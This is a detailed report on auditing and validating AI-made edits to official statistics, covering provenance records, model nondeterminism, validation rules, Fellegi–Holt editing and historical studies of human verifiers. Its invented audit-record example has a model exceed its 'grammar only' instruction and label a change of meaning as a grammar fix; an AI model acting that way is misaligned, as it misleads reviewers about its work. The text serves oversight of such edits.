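Commercial products often undo less than a user would expect from their menus. Claude Code, a programming agent that can also edit data files, saves a checkpoint before each of the user's instructions. Its maker, Anthropic, says that restoring a checkpoint reverses changes the agent made with its file-editing tools but not changes made by commands it ran. An agent would probably clean a large table by running a script, so restoring a checkpoint would not undo that edit. Nor would it undo most edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) or most changes that people make outside the program. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's saved files about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic tells users to rely on version control for permanent history.

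*View and revert changes made by AI agent*, a guide to CluedIn's data-management software, explains how a user can revert everything an agent did in one job or everything it did to one record. The guide lists no way to revert a single value. If the agent corrected a firm's address but introduced an error in its turnover, reverting the record would also undo the address correction.

Undo is rarer still in AI agents that run continuously and keep their own memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, finds that rollback is the capability they most often lack, and that very few can reverse effects outside the system. A file that a statistical office has already sent to another institution is one such effect.

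### What an audit record contains

Clinical research has long required records of changes to data. ACRP's *Audit Trail*, a glossary entry from a professional association, quotes the international guideline for clinical trials, which says an audit trail should show the initial entry and every change, who made it, when and, where applicable, why. The computer should generate and timestamp the record automatically. The guideline doesn't bind statistical offices, but it is a reasonable minimum for them.

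A machine edit needs more than this, since "who" is partly a piece of software that its maker may replace next month. For decisions made by a model, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) lists the model's version, the exact input, the settings, any estimate of confidence, and the rule that turned the output into an action. An invented record for the credit-union note might look like this:

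| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Coverage note, household credit series | Find the note again |
| Old text | series excludes credit unions before 2015 | Restore it |
| New text | The series excludes credit unions from 2015 | See what the reviewer saw |
| Model and version | Model X, version 4.1 | Find other edits by the same version |
| Instruction | House rules, version 12: correct grammar only | Check whether the model followed its instructions |
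| Reason | Grammar | Compare the stated reason with the change |
| Approver and decision | J. Smith, accepted, source not opened | Know how thorough the check was |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:05 | Put edits in order |

An office that discovers the error can use this record to see that the model went beyond its instructions and to search for other notes that the same model version edited. The entry under "Reason" may be inaccurate if the model wrote it, because a model can describe a change of meaning as a grammar correction.

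Existing tools record only some of these fields. The lumberjack log has the old and new values, the time and the code, but no columns for a user, a reason or an approver. Scrub Data's list of what it records for each step includes the user and the request but not the model's version.

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, is the usual starting point for exchanging such records between systems. Its three basic concepts for describing provenance are entities (things such as files or notes), activities (which use or produce entities) and agents (people, organisations or programs that bear some responsibility). The old credit-union note is an entity, the rewriting is an activity, and the language model is a software agent. The new note is a second entity, linked to the first as a revision. PROV can also record that the model acted on behalf of the statistician, who under the standard's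 definition retains some responsibility for the outcome.

In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extend the standard to cover the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. They demonstrated it on a planned 3D-printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model chooses settings layer by layer and an early mistake can affect later layers. A user can trace a bad result back to the prompt that led to it, but the first implementation stores only an ID and a name for the agent itself.

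Standards for recording the reviewer's part are less developed. *LLMography* (2026) points out that general provenance standards don't specify how to record accepted suggestions, rejected alternatives or human validation. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) makes a similar criticism of newer standards for AI systems, which describe the call to the model or the agent's actions but leave out the user's assessment. PROV allows extensions, so an office can add its own fields, but another institution's software may not be able to interpret them.

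PROV also has no direct way to express that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). This link is the most important one for the credit-union note, because a record can show that the statistician opened the central bank's document without showing whether the document agreed with the note.

### Why running the model again is not enough

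An office that saves only the prompt often cannot reproduce the model's answer when someone asks about it, even at "temperature 0". At this setting, a model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A model's provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions, so the answer to one request can depend on how busy the server is. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which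 one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

*The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, a blog post about the lab's work, reports that 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that accuracy can also vary, by up to 9% for a small reasoning model, depending on the number and type of processors and how many requests are processed together.

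An office that runs a model on its own computers can prevent this. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab got identical output in 1,000 runs by fixing the order of the additions, although this makes a model slower. A commercial service may retire the model. Requests to a retired model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A redirected request is harder to notice than a failed one. Databricks' *Retired models policy* states that from 19 November 2026 its platform sends requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so an office that reran an old prompt there would get an answer from a different model.

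*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that variation in a model's output matters only if it changes something relevant to the process. If a model assigns the same occupation code twice but words its explanations differently, the statistics are the same. When a model rewrites a note, however, the wording is the output, so an auditor needs the exact version that the statistician approved. A note takes up perhaps a few hundred bytes, so keeping both versions requires almost no extra storage.

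## Automatic checks before edited data are loaded

After a statistician approves an edit, the office can run automatic checks on the file before loading it. Evidence on these checks comes from mathematical analysis of what a rule can detect in principle and from benchmark tests, in which researchers put known errors into data and count how many a program finds.

*Data Validation* (van der Loo and de Jonge, 2020) defines a validation rule as a test that at least one possible dataset passes and at least one fails. A rule that every possible dataset passes checks nothing, and such rules are easy to write for text. For example, anything a language model returns will satisfy a rule that a note must consist of characters.

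A rule can also return "not available" instead of true or false. For example, if a machine edit deletes a firm's profit, a program can no longer test whether profit equals turnover minus total costs. An office that blocks only files that fail a rule would let this deletion through.

### Five layers of checks

Offices usually start with simple checks and move on to those that need more information. The table continues the example of three firms with turnovers of 120, 340 and 95, in which a program changes Firm B's 340 to 430. The limits of 350 characters and 1% are invented.

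| Layer | Rule | Edit that fails |
|---|---|---|
| File structure | Columns in the file = columns in the definition | The software drops the column for the unit |
| Codes and lengths | Code ∈ permitted list; length of note ≤ 350 | A country code that doesn't exist; a note of 400 characters |
| Within a record | Profit = Turnover − Total costs | Turnover 500, total costs 400, profit 10 |
| Across periods | −10% ≤ (new − previous) / previous ≤ 10% | Firm B's 430, if it reported 350 last quarter (up 23%) |
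| Effect on totals | −1% ≤ (total after editing − total before) / total before ≤ 1% | The total rises from 555 to 645 (up 16%) |

The first four layers follow Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union. *Validation levels* (Morente-Oria, 2025) describes Eurostat's six levels, which also include comparisons with other sources. For example, country A's reported exports to country B should equal B's reported imports from A.

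The last layer is particularly useful for machine edits because it compares the same data before and after the software changed them. But it misses errors that cancel out. If the program also lowered another firm's turnover by 90, the total would stay at 555 and the check would find nothing.

It makes sense to block a file that fails one of the first three layers, since that nearly always means something is wrong. If a file fails one of the last two, it makes sense to ask a person, because the data may be correct. For example, a firm's turnover can really rise by 23%.

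### Changing the fewest fields

To apply the Fellegi–Holt principle of changing as few fields as possible, a program looks for the set S of fields with the smallest

Σ w(i), summed over the fields i in S,

such that some new values for the fields in S would make the whole record pass. If every weight w(i) is 1, the sum is simply the number of fields. An office can give a higher weight to a field it trusts, which makes the program less likely to change it.

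Suppose a firm reports a turnover of 50, costs of 400 and a profit of 100, and the office has these rules:

- Turnover − Costs = Profit
- Profit ≤ 0.5 × Turnover
- Profit ≥ −0.1 × Turnover
- Turnover ≥ 0 and Costs ≥ 0

The first rule fails, because 50 − 400 is −350. The program tests whether changing one field is enough.

| Field changed | Value the first rule requires | Does the record now pass? |
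|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 500 | Yes |
| Costs | −50 | No, costs can't be negative |
| Profit | −350 | No, the lowest permitted profit is −5 |

Only a change to turnover works, and the firm probably left off a zero.

By combining rules, a program can more quickly find the field to change. If profit is turnover minus costs, and must be at least −10% of turnover, then costs can't exceed 110% of turnover. Here costs are 400 and that limit is 55, so either turnover or costs must change. Profit is 100, which exceeds its limit of half of turnover (25), so either turnover or profit must change. Turnover is the only field in both pairs. However, large surveys can imply too many rules to write down. *Extending the Fellegi-Holt Model of Statistical Data Editing* (2002), a US Census Bureau paper, mentions situations with more than 10^30 distinct patterns.

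The method also needs rules that don't contradict each other. Van der Loo and de Jonge give the example of one rule that requires men's income to be above 2,000 and another that requires it to be below 1,000. No man's record can satisfy both, so a program that changes the fewest fields could make every man's record pass by changing the recorded sex. Software can check the rules for such conflicts before the office uses them.

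Scholtus points out in *An error localisation problem with hard and soft edits* that the Fellegi–Holt principle treats every rule as absolute, even those meant only to mark a value as suspicious. If an office included the 10% limit on growth, the program would wrongly change the figures of a firm that had really grown by 23%.

### Records that pass every rule and are still wrong

Often more than one change would make a record pass the rules. For the firm that reported a turnover of 500, costs of 400 and a profit of 10, the program could change any of the three figures. If the true profit is 100, changing turnover or costs instead replaces a correct value with a wrong one, and the record still passes every rule.

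Statistics Canada's software chooses between such solutions at random, according to its guide *Error Localization*. Higher weights on turnover and costs would make it change the profit figure. The office can also fix the random generator's starting number so that rerunning the program on the same data changes the same fields.

The principle can also lead to a wrong result when only one or two solutions exist. Suppose the same firm swaps its turnover and costs by mistake, reporting a turnover of 400, costs of 500 and a profit of 100. A person would probably notice and swap them back. But that changes two fields, and the program can make the record pass by changing only one, either raising turnover to 600 or cutting costs to 300. Either way, both turnover and costs are wrong.

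Statistics Netherlands found differences when it compared automatic and manual correction of the same business data. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* reports that human editors sometimes corrected records by swapping costs and revenues or moving part of an amount from one field to another. The paper tests a method that allows such repairs, using 1,025 artificial records with one to three errors each.

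With equal weights, the ordinary Fellegi–Holt method missed 13% of the wrong values and marked 8% of the correct ones for change. In 76% of records, it marked all the wrong values and no others. The extended method missed 6% of the wrong values, marked 4% of the correct ones and got 87% of records exactly right. The comparison was tilted towards the extended method, because the repairs it could choose from matched the kinds of error in the data. Surprisingly, weights based on how often each error occurred made the ordinary method worse, with only 68% of records exactly right, so an office should test its weights before relying on them.

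### AI agents that clean data without a clean reference

AI agents face the same problem when they correct data without a clean copy to compare against. Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, tested seven setups on German credit records, health records and readings from radiation sensors. Each setup ran three times on each dataset with added errors and three times on each original dataset, for 126 runs in total. Six setups used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, which received at most ten sample records. The seventh was an ordinary program that applied fixed checks.

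Fadlallah added 30 to 33 errors to each dataset. Ten were missing values, and the rest included numbers out of range, values of the wrong type, duplicate rows, invalid categories and impossible timestamps. Fadlallah also added five unusual but valid values to each dataset to see whether the software would leave them alone. The table shows the results for five of the setups on the data with added errors.

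| Setup | Added errors found | Flags that matched an added error | Repairs that matched no added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks, no AI | 48% | 69% | 17% |
| Model with column descriptions and sample records | 1% | 7% | 22% |
| Model with summary statistics | 20% | 73% | 11% |
| The same, plus checks it could run | 27% | 88% | 0% |
| The same, plus reference documents and a cautious repair policy | 30% | 89% | none made |

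Fixed checks found the most errors but also did the most measurable damage. Besides the 17% of repairs that matched no added error, about 6% changed values that the program should have kept, flagged or left to a person. Some of the 17% may have been justified, since the original datasets probably already contained errors.

Giving the model checks it could run made its flags more accurate. Misplaced repairs also fell from 11% to 0%, but this is weaker evidence because each figure is an average over nine runs, and a single bad run could account for the 11%. The most cautious setup did no damage, but only because it made no repairs.

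When the setups tried to repair an added error, one proposed the known correct value about 3% of the time, and the others never did. A rule can establish that an age of 240 is impossible, but it can't supply the person's real age. Reference documents didn't solve this either. In the setups that ranked sources and checked citations, nearly every rule the model wrote cited some evidence, but the cited passages shared almost no wording with the decisions they were meant to support.

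A larger model that could read the whole dataset would probably find more errors, but it would still need the firm's questionnaire, or something like it, to recover a value that the data don't contain.

### Checks on edited text

A note on a monthly exchange-rate series might read "US dollars per euro, end of period", meaning each figure is the rate on the last day of the month. If a model changes this to "US dollars per euro, period average", the figures will appear to be monthly averages, and anyone who uses them to convert a month's sales will get the wrong amount.

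The new phrase passes a spelling check and is only one character longer than the original. It also passes a schema check, which compares the file with its structure definition. According to the National Statistical Office of Thailand's *Fusion Metadata Registry*, a definition can limit free text by type, length and pattern, or replace it with a list of permitted codes. Limits on free text do not test whether a statement is true.

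Codes partly solve this problem. SDMX has a standard code list for the dates or periods in which an office collected its observations. If an office stores the collection date or period as a code as well as in the note, a program can detect when the two disagree.

For facts without a code, a program can extract the protected items from both versions of a note. These are numbers, dates, units and defined terms such as "end of period". The rule is then

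K(old text) = K(new text),

where K is the list of protected items in a text. If the lists differ, the program holds the edit until a person confirms the change. This would catch the exchange-rate edit, because "end of period" disappears from the list and "period average" takes its place.

The check misses anything that isn't on the list. In the credit-union note, 2015 appears in both versions, so the edit passes unless the office has also listed words like "before" and "from". The check also doesn't compare what each number refers to. If a model turns "3% in 2024 and 5% in 2025" into "5% in 2024 and 3% in 2025", the edit passes despite the changed meaning because both versions contain the same items. The check also raises false alarms, for instance when a model replaces "1,000 million" with "1 billion".

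Ahir (2026), in *IDRAAK*, tested a more elaborate version on engineering requirements, such as how quickly a device must respond. The program breaks each sentence into parts, including numbers, units, conditions and whether something is mandatory, and compares the parts. Of the 890 altered sentences in the test set, 748 had changed in meaning and 142 were harmless rewordings.

The rules caught 95% of the edits that reversed a statement but only 60% of those that changed a technical term, the closest category to the exchange-rate edit. GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, caught more than 91% of every type when given six worked examples in a single request. The rules' overall F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, was 0.898. Flagging every sentence would have scored higher, at 0.913, because most of the sentences had changed in meaning.

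Both methods did worse on everyday language. On 805 pairs of similar sentences, the rules detected almost no differences in meaning. The model classified 74% of the pairs correctly, compared with 60% for always answering "no change". Statistical notes probably fall between engineering requirements and everyday prose, so an office would have to test either method on its own notes. The office could reasonably use both, since the rules take almost no time to run and show exactly which item changed.

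Comparing texts field by field also works better than measuring their general similarity. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses a separate comparison program for each of 52 kinds of document. The recipe program treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal but penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g. General similarity scores and a language model acting as judge accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in these more exact scores.

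The same study shows why an office should also check the parts of a file that nobody asked the model to change. Over 20 demanding edits, such as splitting a ledger by category and merging it again, three leading models from spring 2026 lost an average of 25% of the content. Correcting commas in a short note is far easier and newer models may do better, but a model that returns a whole file can still alter any part of it. A simple rule catches this:

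new value = old value, for every item not on the list of approved edits.

This rule needs no understanding of the content, so it works equally well for text and numbers.

### A staging area and approvals that lapse

An office can apply that rule in a staging area, which holds edited data apart from the production database until they pass every check. This separation lets the office check and load exactly what the statistician approved.

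When the statistician accepts an edit, the program can calculate a hash of the new text, a short code that in practice changes if even one character does. It calculates the hash again just before loading. If a colleague has corrected a typing error in the meantime, the two codes differ, and the edit goes back for approval. Without this step, the office might load a version that the statistician hasn't approved.

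Eurostat offers national offices something similar for the files they send it. The *EDAMIS pre-validation user guide* (Amigo, 2026) describes an optional service that applies the same rules as an official transmission. It checks a file's structure first, and its content only if the structure is correct. Eurostat doesn't process or publish files submitted for pre-validation, and deletes them after three days. Pre-validation is not linked to the official transmission, so an office can pass it and then send a different file. Eurostat protects against this by checking the official file as well.

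An approval should also lapse if the source changes. Suppose a statistician approves the note "series excludes credit unions before 2015" after reading the central bank's description, and the bank then corrects the year to 2016. The source no longer supports the note, even though the note hasn't changed. Under a strict rule, an approval therefore remains valid only while both the source and the edit stay the same.

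OpenSanctions, which publishes data on people and companies under sanctions, uses a language model to extract defendants' names from web pages such as notices of regulatory action and to classify each defendant as a person or a company. OpenSanctions' *Data Reviews* documents the review process, including the source code. The software saves the language model's original answer and a second copy that a reviewer can correct. It checks corrections against the data model, so a reviewer can't enter an invalid type of defendant. The next run uses the data only if the reviewer has accepted them. The developer of each dataset can choose whether unaccepted items block the whole release or only produce a warning.

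When the software reads the page again, it compares the source and the model's answer with the saved versions.

| Source | Model's answer | Accepted review |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Remains valid |
| Same | Different | Remains valid |
| Different | Same | Remains valid |
| Different | Different | Lapses, and a person has to review it again |

The second row saves a lot of work because language models often word the same answer differently, and the strict rule would require a new review each time. But if a better model corrects a mistake that the reviewer missed, the software keeps the old answer. Developers can force a new review by raising a version number, which cancels all earlier approvals that the new version applies to.

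The third row is riskier for statistics. If a page changes but the model fails to detect the change and gives the same answer, no one reviews that answer again. In the credit-union case, the central bank could correct the year to 2016 while the note still showed 2015 and its approval remained valid.

When OpenSanctions checks whether a plain-text source has changed, it ignores differences such as a full stop after "Inc". This is sensible for company names, but the same comparison would probably treat −5 and 5 as equal. A statistical office that copied this design would need to compare numbers exactly, and would be safer letting an approval lapse whenever the source changes.

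Reviewers can also lose work in this system. If a reviewer corrects an item but doesn't accept it, the software overwrites the correction when the model's answer changes. According to a comment in the code, this is because the developers improve their prompts more often than reviewers leave corrections unaccepted.

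## What statistical offices found when they tested their own verifiers

Statistical offices tested their verifiers decades before language models existed. In most of these tests the first coder was a person, but the verifiers were in the same position as someone who reviews machine edits today, since they saw an answer and decided whether to change it. The offices checked how well the verifiers did by having skilled coders redo a sample of real production work.

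### The 1965 Swedish census

When Statistics Sweden planned the coding of its 1965 census, it considered only dependent verification. It began to doubt the method after hearing of evaluation results from the US Census Bureau, and in 1967 it ran its own test, which Lyberg describes. The office took a sample of census forms that verifiers had already checked. Three especially skilled coders then coded each form without seeing one another's answers. If at least two agreed, their code counted as the true one, and if all three differed, an expert decided. The office compared this code with the codes on file before and after verification.

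Lyberg gives detailed results for an easy item and a difficult one, both from the same part of the sample.

| | Relationship to head of household (one digit) | Industry (three digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases compared | 1,147 | 548 |
| Errors before verification | 19 (1.7%) | 80 (14.6%) |
| Errors after verification | 9 (0.8%) | 53 (9.7%) |
| Reduction | 53% | 34% |

Verification worked least well on the industry codes, the item that needed it most. Nearly one in ten was still wrong after a verifier had reviewed all of them.

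The reductions may understate the detection rates. A verifier who replaces a wrong code with another wrong one has detected the error without reducing the count, and a verifier who changes a correct code to a wrong one adds to the count. The detection rate for industry codes was therefore at least 34%.

Lyberg thinks the test probably exaggerates how ineffective verification was. On industry codes, the three skilled coders all agreed in only 86% of cases. Where they split two to one, the test counted a clerk's code as an error even if it matched the third skilled coder's. Some of those codes were surely defensible. When the office gave three skilled coders the same forms again three weeks later, they coded some differently from the first time. The 53% for the easy item is also rough, because it rests on only 19 errors.

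Even with generous allowances, verification left a large share of the errors in place, and it cost more than 20% as much as the original coding. Lyberg argues that the money wasn't wasted, because people code more carefully when they know a check exists. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure it. Statistics Sweden later used a rule of thumb that a dependent verifier leaves half of the errors unchanged.

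The remaining errors can badly distort comparisons of the same people over time. If a coder gives someone the wrong occupation in one survey and the right one in the next, the file shows a change of occupation that never happened. An early study of the Swedish labour force survey, which Lyberg summarises, found that only 40% of recorded moves between major occupation groups were real and that coding errors accounted for the rest.

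### American death certificates

The US National Center for Health Statistics coded the causes of death on almost 2 million certificates a year. About 26 coders assigned a number to each medical condition that doctors had written down. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, compared several ways of checking this work. They chose 30 of the 472 batches processed between July 1974 and March 1975 and used the 8,973 certificates, one in ten, that the center had already selected from those batches for routine checks.

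Six people coded each certificate. The production coder and two others had already done so independently as part of the routine check. For the study, a dependent verifier reviewed the production coder's codes and changed those that seemed wrong. An expert did the same, but could also see the codes of one of the other two. A second expert coded the certificate without seeing anyone else's work. Harris and French used this last set of codes, adjusted for the expert's own mistakes, as their best measure of the truth.

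| Method | Estimated error rate of the production coders |
|---|---|
| Expert who saw no earlier codes (best estimate of the truth) | 4.27% |
| Three independent coders, majority decides | 3.75% |
| Dependent verifier | 3.67% |
| Two independent coders, expert settles their disagreements | 3.05% |

The last method gave the lowest figure because it counted errors only where the two coders disagreed, so it missed cases where both made the same mistake.

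By this measure, a single dependent verifier did almost as well as three independent coders. But the measure only estimates how many errors the production coders made, and a verifier can get that number right while flagging the wrong codes. Before an adjustment for ambiguous cases, the dependent verifiers had reported 1,168 errors (4.24%), and the true number was 1,180. Harris and French checked which codes these were, and their counts fill most of the table of four outcomes introduced earlier. The figures marked "about" follow from the total number of codes.

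| | Code was right | Code was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted it | about 26,090 | 369 | about 26,460 |
| Verifier changed it | 357 | 811 | 1,168 |
| Total | about 26,450 | 1,180 | about 27,630 |

The verifiers found 811 of the 1,180 errors, a detection rate of 69%. They missed 369 errors and changed 357 correct codes. Because these two numbers happened to be almost equal, the total number of changes nearly matched the number of errors. An office that judges its reviewers by how many corrections they make could be misled in this way.

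The 69% detection rate overstates how much better these verifiers did than the Swedish ones. If their changes had gone into the database, it would have contained at least 726 wrong codes, 369 that they missed and 357 that they introduced, a reduction of at most 38%. Some of the 357 changes were probably harmless, because a condition can have more than one acceptable code. Harris and French estimated that this was true of 156 of the reported errors, and subtracted them to get the 3.67% in the earlier table. If all 156 were among the 357, the reduction could have been as high as 52%. The Swedish verifiers achieved reductions of 34% and 53%.

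Some of the coding errors did not reach the published figures, because a certificate often lists several conditions and most tables use only the underlying cause of death. The error rate for the underlying cause was 2.21%, and fell to 1.78% when Harris and French grouped the causes into 281 categories.

### Why these verifiers did unusually well

Earlier studies had found that dependent verifiers missed between 30% and 70% of errors, depending on how difficult the coding was. The verifiers in the death-certificate study missed 31%, near the low end of that range. They were among the best coders in the unit, knew someone would review their work, and had no quota to meet.

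Ordinary verifiers had worked under very different conditions on the 1973 data. The center had introduced three-way independent verification for the 1970 data, but it used dependent verification for 1973 to speed up processing. The verifiers knew that almost nobody would check their work. The center paid cash awards for above-average volume, and verifiers had to retype only the records they changed, so accepting codes was the quickest way to earn an award.

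Dependent verification put the error rate at 2.5% for 1973. For 1974 the center again used three independent coders, and the estimate rose to 3.2%, although the staff and coding instructions were virtually the same. Harris and French take this as evidence that dependent verifiers had been overlooking errors. Part of the rise may also be because verifiers in 1973 could change an ambiguous code without recording it as an error.

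Software has removed some of these pressures. In a tool with a revert button, rejecting an edit takes one click, the same as accepting it. But typing a better version still takes longer, and so does opening the source to check the edit. An office that counts how many items each reviewer finishes in a day would recreate much of the old incentive.

Incentives don't explain everything, since seeing an earlier answer seems to have influenced even the experts. The same six people took turns in both expert roles. When they could see earlier codes, they put the production coders' error rate at 3.60%, roughly a sixth lower than the 4.27% they found when they couldn't. Both figures exclude errors that the experts had charged wrongly. Harris and French doubt that the rate was lower simply because seeing other people's codes made the experts aware of more acceptable alternatives. The experts listed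 alternative codes about equally often in both roles, for 394 certificates when they saw earlier codes and 404 when they did not.

Seeing earlier codes may also have helped the experts avoid errors of their own. Their error rate was 0.56% when they saw the codes and 1.26% when they didn't. This comparison is less reliable, because Harris and French often decided which expert was wrong by checking whether the other coders agreed, and one expert had seen some of those coders' work.

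*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) describes an audit of a language model's codes. The researcher read the model's reasons for each code but had to judge the code from the original passage alone. The paper notes that the model's framing of the passage may still have influenced the judgement, but it didn't measure how much.

### Simple items, difficult items and whole batches

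Harris reported in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* (1984) that dependent verification was more effective for items that need no judgement, such as sex, age and place of birth. A verifier can check an age by comparing two numbers, but to check a cause of death they have to work out the right code first, and it is easier to start from the one already there. Harris found that independent verification was much more accurate for medical coding.

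Reviewing a single file of machine edits can involve both comparison and research. A reviewer can confirm that a model left all the years in a note unchanged by comparing the two versions, but has to do research to check whether a changed year is correct. A reviewer may be very reliable at one task and poor at the other, so an office that tests its reviewers should report the results for each separately.

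Offices also use verifiers to decide whether a whole batch is good enough, so the errors verifiers miss affect that decision too. Lyberg cites two papers on the subject by George Minton, a statistician at the US Census Bureau. The 1969 paper deals with dependent and independent verification, and the 1972 paper deals with how verifiers' mistakes affect decisions based on samples.

In Harris's example of the second problem, a verifier checks 90 codes from a batch, and the office accepts the batch if the verifier reports 7 or fewer errors. Suppose 14% of the codes in the batch are wrong. The sample will then contain about 13 errors on average. A perfect verifier would report them all, and the office would accept the batch only 5.3% of the time. A verifier who misses half of the errors would report about 6, and the office would accept the batch 70.6% of the time.

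When the true error rate is 4% or less, the two verifiers lead to almost the same decisions, because the office accepts nearly every batch with either one. A weak verifier can therefore seem adequate for years and then fail when the quality of the work suddenly drops, for instance after a faulty model update.

### Who should code first

Offices usually have their weaker coders do the coding and their stronger coders check it. Lyberg argues for the opposite. Suppose the stronger coders make errors in 10% of cases and the weaker coders in 20%, and verifiers from either group correct half of the errors they see. After verification, errors remain in 5% of cases if the stronger coders do the coding and in 10% if the weaker coders do it.

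| First coders | Verifiers | Errors before verification | Errors after verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker group | Stronger group | 20% | 20% × 50% = 10% |
| Stronger group | Weaker group | 10% | 10% × 50% = 5% |

Harris and French also recommend putting the better coders on production work. Planners proposed this arrangement for the 1965 and 1970 Swedish censuses, but Lyberg reports "psychological resistance" among managers.

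The argument assumes that both groups correct about the same share of errors, though the shares could differ by a fairly wide margin before it failed. If the weaker coders correct 50%, the stronger ones would have to correct 75% for the usual arrangement to do equally well, since 20% × 25% is also 5%. Lyberg says the share was rather stable in the Swedish evaluations.

An office also has to know who its better coders are, and training tests only partly predict this. For the 1990 US census, the Census Bureau's *Effectiveness of Quality Assurance* compared coders' average test scores with their later error rates. Coders with higher scores tended to make fewer errors, but the correlations were modest, at −0.29 for industry and −0.44 for occupation. Nearly everyone passed the tests, so the correlations provide little evidence about people who would have failed.

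Now suppose the first coder is a language model that miscodes 10% of cases, while the office's clerks miscode 20%. By the same arithmetic, the model should still go first. The office also no longer has to choose, as the Swedish planners did, between using its best people for coding and using them for checking.

The assumption about verifiers is less safe. A better first coder may mainly avoid obvious errors and still make the subtle ones. In an invented example, verifiers correct 65% of obvious errors and 15% of subtle ones. In 100 cases, the clerks make 14 obvious errors and 6 subtle ones, and the verifiers correct 10 of the 20 on average. The model makes 4 obvious errors and the same 6 subtle ones, and the verifiers correct 3.5 of the 10 on average. Putting the model first still leaves fewer errors, 6.5 instead of 10, but the gain is smaller than the Swedish calculation predicts. The verifiers'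 detection rate also falls from 50% to 35%, even though they are just as careful as before.

Lyberg's calculation also leaves out overcorrection. If q is the first coder's error rate, d the share of errors that the verifier corrects, and f the share of correct codes that the verifier spoils, the error rate after verification is

q × (1 − d) + (1 − q) × f.

In the next table, d is 50%, the Swedish rule of thumb, and f is 1.35%, the rate from the death-certificate study (357 out of about 26,450).

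| First coder's error rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Error rate after verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.3% |

In the last row, verification makes the data slightly worse. With these rates, the break-even point is an error rate of about 2.6%. That figure is rough, because it combines two countries and two kinds of coding, and some of the American changes were harmless. If 156 of them were, f would be about 0.8% and verification would lower the 2% error rate to about 1.7%. Still, as the first coder improves, an office gains less from having people check every item and has more reason to worry about the errors they introduce.

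In 1978, Statistics Sweden used a program to code the purchases that people had written in their diaries for a survey of household spending. The program looked up each purchase in a dictionary of known descriptions. It coded 65% of them with an error rate below 1%, and clerks coded the rest. At that error rate, dependent verification of the program's codes might well have added more errors than it removed.

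A single model also concentrates errors more than a large staff does. Lyberg warns that systematic coding errors can seriously distort statistical tables. If one clerk out of 300 misunderstands the code for care workers, the effect on a national table is small, but a model that misapplies the code may put every care worker in the country in the wrong category. Svensson's *Coding of survey responses* describes Statistics Sweden's later policy of spreading each survey over many coders for this reason. However, a consistent mistake is easier to correct once found, because the office can search for every case.

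### The cost of independent verification

By 1986 Statistics Sweden had more or less replaced dependent with independent verification. Lyberg considers independent verification more reliable but also more expensive, slower and more disruptive, and its cost kept the office from using it for all of the 1970 census. Supervisors also took longer to find out that a coder's work was getting worse, because they had to wait for the other coders to finish.

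Statistical offices have dropped independent checks under pressure. The Census Bureau stopped them during a clerical geocoding operation, in which clerks assign addresses to places on a map, because it would probably have missed its deadline otherwise. The divisions responsible agreed to accept a risk of lower quality.

One way to save money is to call in a third coder only when the first two disagree. The US and Swedish censuses of 1970 both did this, and the National Center for Health Statistics adopted a version in 1982 in which an adjudicator settles disagreements. Harris calculated from the death-certificate study that two coders would disagree on fewer than 7% of codes. Together with smaller samples, the change cut the annual resources for checking medical coding by 75%. But because of the smaller samples, the new plan accepted 30% of batches with 10% errors, which the old plan almost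 never accepted.

In the 1990 US census, a program tried to code every written description of an industry or occupation, and clerks coded the cases it couldn't complete. To verify the program's codes independently, the Census Bureau mixed copies of each sampled case into the work of three different clerks. If at least two clerks agreed on a code other than the program's, the bureau counted an error. An office could audit a language model in the same way, without showing the clerks the model's answers.

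Svensson's account of Swedish practice from 2011 gives a minimum for such audits. At least once every three years, the office was to choose a suitable survey and have people independently recode at least 5% of the answers that the dictionary program had coded. Where the codes differed, someone decided which was right. Three years is a reasonable interval for a dictionary that changes only when the office edits it, but it may be too long for a commercial language model, which could be withdrawn before the next audit.

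An audit of 5% of records leaves the rest unchecked, so correcting only the sampled records does little to improve the published figures. Svensson prefers to use the sample to adjust the totals. If a program puts 100,000 people in the category "manager", and the audit finds that 4% of them belong elsewhere and that the program missed no managers, the office can publish an estimate of 96,000 without knowing which 4,000 records are wrong. This works for totals but doesn't help a researcher who wants to identify the individual managers.

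### When independent coders make the same mistake

Independent verification fails when two coders choose the same wrong code. Harris reports that when all three coders of a death certificate agreed, their code was correct 98.5% of the time, but when only two agreed, it was correct slightly less than 80% of the time. When coders split two to one on certificates that at least one expert considered ambiguous, the expert who worked alone accepted the outvoted code about 41% of the time. In nearly half of those cases, that expert also accepted the majority's code.

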